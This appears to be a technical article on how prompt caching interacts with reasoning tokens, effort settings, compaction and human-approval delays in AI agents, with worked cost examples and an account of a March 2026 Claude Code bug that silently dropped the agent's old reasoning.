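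Martin describes an automated cost audit of an agent running on Opus 5.5 on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. In the audit, about 93% of the prompt could be read from the cache, and doing so cut spending by about 73% without changing the pass rate. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent already used caching, using medium effort and shorter replies saved only about 24%.

### How caching treats reasoning

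Before a model writes anything, it processes the prompt. For each token, it calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. Prompt caching stores these numbers so the provider can load them instead of calculating them again.

The numbers a transformer computes for each token depend on the tokens before it. If the word "unused" near the start of a prompt changes to "in use", the provider can reuse the numbers for everything before that word. It has to process the rest of the prompt again, because the numbers for later tokens may be wrong even where the text is identical.

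Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains how its system finds text it can reuse. A harness marks a point in the prompt, usually the end, and the system stores an entry under a hash, a short code calculated from everything up to that point. On the next request, the system calculates the hash at the new marked point and looks for a matching entry. If it finds none, it moves back one block at a time, checking up to 20 positions in all. Any change before a stored point produces a different hash, so that entry no longer matches.

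A harness can't put a marker on a thinking block, but the system caches thinking along with the tool calls and results around it. Using r for reasoning, a for an action and o for a tool's output, the first three requests look like this:

```
Request 1:  question                           → r1, a1
Request 2:  question, r1, a1, o1               → r2, a2
Request 3:  question, r1, a1, o1, r2, a2, o2   → r3, a3
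```

The model writes its first reasoning, r₁, in response to the first request, and the developer pays for it as output. The second request sends r₁ back with the tool call, a₁, and its result, o₁. The system reads the question from the cache and adds r₁, a₁ and o₁ to the cache. From the third request onward, it reads r₁ from the cache too. On Opus 5.5, generating a token of thinking costs a hundred times as much as reading it once from the cache.

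Claude's cache entries last five minutes by default, counted from the start of the request that last used them. If the model thinks and writes for four minutes, the harness has only one minute to run the tool and send the next request. Human approval can easily take longer. If someone spends 20 minutes deciding whether to allow a deletion before the agent's 40th request, the cache will have expired, and processing 88,000 tokens again costs $0.44 instead of about $0.03. That is a small price for preventing a bad deletion, but it adds up if the agent asks for approval often.

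A developer who expects such waits can choose one-hour storage, which costs $8 per million tokens to write on Opus 5.5. This would add about $0.26 over the 40 requests, less than the cost of a single late expiry. OpenAI's 30-minute storage would outlast the wait for approval in this example.

Several changes that a harness might make for safety also invalidate some or all of the cache. Claude's cache covers tool descriptions first, then the system prompt and then the messages. Changing a tool's description in the ordinary way, for example to warn that its effects are permanent, invalidates everything. Forcing the agent to call a particular tool, on models that allow this, invalidates the messages. A cache also works for only one model, so handing a risky step to a stronger model means processing the whole history again at that model's prices. Reprocessing 88,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5.2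 costs $0.88.

Caching can also fail without any obvious change. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026), a user on OpenAI's forum reported that requests with the same long beginning but a different final message never used the cache, and that OpenAI's system stored the entire prompt again each time. The report is based on one user's tests on a single evening, but it describes the expensive case in the table above. Both companies report cached tokens with each response, so a developer can detect the problem before the bill arrives.

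### Why dropping old reasoning can raise the bill

Removing old thinking makes each request shorter, but it also changes the cached prefix. Everything after the first removed block has to be cached again, including tool results that haven't changed.

Suppose the agent clears all but its latest thinking once, just before its 40th request. The request shrinks from 88,000 tokens to 69,000. But Anthropic's system then has to store 57,000 tokens of old actions and results again at $5 per million, instead of reading them for $0.20 per million. This adds about $0.27 to that request. Each later request saves less than half a cent, so the agent would need about 70 more requests to recover the $0.27.

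Clearing the reasoning at every step is much worse. On the second request, the system caches the question, r₁, a₁ and o₁. If the harness then removes r₁, the third request begins with the question, a₁ and o₁, which no longer matches the cached entry. The third request's entry contains r₂, which the harness removes before the fourth. Each entry is useless by the next request, and only the original question and whatever comes before it stay reusable.

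| Over 40 requests on Opus 5.5 | Keep all thinking | Keep only the latest thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens sent | 1,960,000 | 1,589,500 |
| Cost of input | $0.81 | $6.08 |

The agent that clears its thinking sends 19% fewer tokens, but its input costs more than seven times as much. These figures assume that the harness keeps a separate cache marker at the end of the first 10,000 tokens. Without that marker, input would cost even more once those tokens were more than 20 blocks back.

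Older Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.5, drop earlier thinking whenever the user sends a new message, which invalidates part of the cache at the start of each turn. According to Anthropic, newer models keep earlier thinking partly because doing so preserves the cache, apart from any benefit to accuracy.

### What changing effort does to the cache

Claude's API writes the effort level and thinking mode into the prompt, so changing either one changes the prefix. On any Claude model, switching thinking on or off invalidates the cached messages, and changing the effort level for the whole request can do so too. On Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and earlier models, an effort change can also invalidate the cached tool descriptions and system prompt. Anthropic advises developers to assume that any such change invalidates the whole cache.

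Anthropic demonstrates how changing the effort setting affects caching with three questions about the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. The first request stored 3,546 tokens in the cache, and the second read all of them back. For the third, the developer's script changed the effort from "high" to "medium". The system read nothing from the cache and stored the same 3,546 tokens again. On Opus 5, the model in this example, storing a token costs 12.5 times as much as reading it.

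In the 40-step example on Opus 5.5, raising the effort this way at the last request could add $0.41, as much as generating about 20,600 tokens of thinking. Lowering it again changes the prefix a second time and adds another charge, unless an entry from before the first change is still in the cache. The only loss is money, though. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* lists effort changes among the edits that leave earlier thinking blocks valid, unlike a change to the system prompt, which can make the agent lose both its cache and its reasoning.

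On recent Claude models, a harness can change the effort level without losing the cache by using an empty system message. It adds the message at the end and leaves the original setting unchanged, so the system can still read the old prompt from the cache. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5.1 plans a database migration at "high" effort, and a message then lowers it to "low" before the user asks for a one-sentence summary.

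According to a comment in that example, the new level applies "from the next user turn". Elsewhere, as explained earlier, Anthropic allows such a message directly after a tool result. A developer who relies on such a message to make the model think more before an irreversible action should check that it does.

OpenAI's "configuration_update" item preserves the prefix in the same way, because the harness leaves the request's effort setting unchanged and the update overrides it. Each response still shows the original setting, which can confuse anyone who checks the logs. If an agent starts at "low" and an update raises the effort to "high" before a deletion, the response still shows "low".

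Automatic compaction of the conversation adds a new update with the latest effort level. If the harness instead triggers compaction itself by adding an item to a request, it has to restate the level afterward, or the agent may start the next risky step at its original effort.

### More thought only at risky steps

A developer might want an agent to think hard before deleting a database and very little otherwise. In the priced example, cutting back could save at most $0.57 on Opus 5.5, which is the cost of all the thinking over 40 steps (about 1.4 cents per step). One badly timed effort change can cost $0.41, so a harness that raises and lowers effort around several deletions could easily cost more than it saves.

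The cheapest way to ask for more thinking is to add a sentence to the newest message, which leaves the cached prefix unchanged. A reminder that applies to only one step also preserves the cache on Claude models that support it, provided the harness keeps sending the reminder back in its original place. Anthropic doesn't charge for its input tokens once the API has hidden it from the model. Both methods cost little, but neither guarantees that the model will think.

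Changing effort at the end of the conversation costs little more and has a broader effect. If a model only lets effort be changed for the whole request, the harness can wait until something else has broken the cache. Martin recommends changing effort or model during compaction for this reason. This timing suits an agent that finishes its investigation, compacts the conversation and then starts making changes, but it won't help if a risky step comes up unexpectedly.

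A separate review can be cheaper than changing the main agent's settings. Suppose the harness sends a proposed deletion and the relevant evidence, 5,000 tokens in all, to a new conversation with Opus 5.5. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of thinking and a short verdict, the review costs about $0.06. On Fable 5.2 it would cost about $0.12, compared with $0.88 to hand over the full history. The reviewer would see less of the history, so the saving is only worthwhile if the harness includes the right evidence.

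General instructions to be careful use money less efficiently. In a customer support test that Martin describes, an instruction to verify twice led Opus 5 to look up the order a second time for every refund. Removing this and other outdated instructions reduced the cost of running Opus 5.5 by about 9% and raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points. A second lookup adds nothing if the record can't have changed, but it makes sense just before a deletion if someone could have connected a program to the database since the first lookup.

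### Waiting time

Reasoning also delays the next action. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of thinking take 200 seconds. Caching shortens the time before the model starts writing but doesn't speed up the thinking. Anthropic's fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as fast, at double the price on Opus 5.5. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from "high" to "medium" because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

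### The Claude Code fault of March 2026

Another attempt to reduce delays caused the best-documented failure in handling old reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change it released on March 26, 2026, for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. By then, the cached conversation would have expired, so the model would have to process the whole history again at the user's next message. Anthropic decided to clear the older thinking at that point, to make the first request shorter and cheaper, and then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

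The plan avoided the usual cost of removing reasoning because there was no cache left to lose. In the 88,000-token conversation from the example above, clearing 19,000 tokens of thinking would save about $0.10 on Opus 5.5. But the agent would lose some continuity, since it would have to make at least one request without its older reasoning.

Because of a bug, once a session had passed the one-hour limit, Claude Code had the API keep only the latest block of reasoning on every request until the user closed the program, instead of only on the first request. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent could also lose the reasoning from its current turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

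The change was meant to save tokens, but the constant removals made the agent more forgetful. They also changed the prefix, so requests missed the cache and became more expensive. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One affected how messages queued on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, Anthropic didn't see it even when testing the version customers used.

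Two other changes also made the pattern of complaints harder to see. The lower effort setting had been in place since March 4, and on April 16 Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. In a later test, that instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague decline in quality.

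Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. It later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The fault affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and related products, but not developers who used the API directly. Anthropic did not publish data on how often the agent made mistakes or whether any of them did lasting harm. But the episode shows that an agent can lose its reasoning and keep working without an error message. A harness could detect a similar fault by tracking how many tokens it reads from the cache and how many thinking blocks it sends back, since both should usually grow during a long task.

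### Clearing thinking and compacting the conversation

An agent that runs for hundreds of steps may eventually have to free up context space. It can clear its old thinking or compact the conversation into a summary.

Clearing thinking leaves the actions and tool results in place, so the agent can work out again why it spared db_17. Clearing also frees relatively little space in the running example, because thinking is only a quarter of what each step adds.

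Some Claude models check whether earlier text has changed, so the way thinking is removed affects whether the remaining blocks stay valid. They stay valid when Anthropic's context-editing feature clears the thinking. A harness that removes blocks itself has to start with the oldest and work forward, because removing one from the middle invalidates all the thinking after it. Some OpenAI models can be set to use only the reasoning items from the current turn, so the harness can leave earlier ones in place.

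Clearing reasoning or old tool results in large batches is cheaper than clearing a little at a time, because each removal can force the provider to cache the rest of the conversation again. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, from a third-party course, recommends setting a minimum amount to clear so that the saving justifies the new cache write.

Compaction frees much more space than clearing only the thinking. Suppose the agent replaces everything after its first 10,000 tokens with a 3,000-token summary. On Opus 5.5, reading the cached conversation, writing the summary and storing it would cost about $0.09. Each later request would contain about 75,000 fewer tokens and cost 1.5 cents less, so the agent would recover the cost after about six requests. Clearing only the thinking took about 70 requests to recover its cost, because the provider still had to store all the actions and results again.

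In exchange, the agent loses its reasoning and any evidence that the summary omits, such as the configuration file for db_17. A mistake in the summary can also be harder to notice than a mistake in the old reasoning, because the agent can no longer check it against the original tool results.

A one-sentence note about db_17, like the one for a handover between models, also reduces the loss here. If the model writes the note as ordinary text, it remains when the thinking is cleared, and the harness can add it after the summary when compacting the conversation. The note is about 20 tokens long, so it costs a small fraction of a cent to write and almost nothing to keep.
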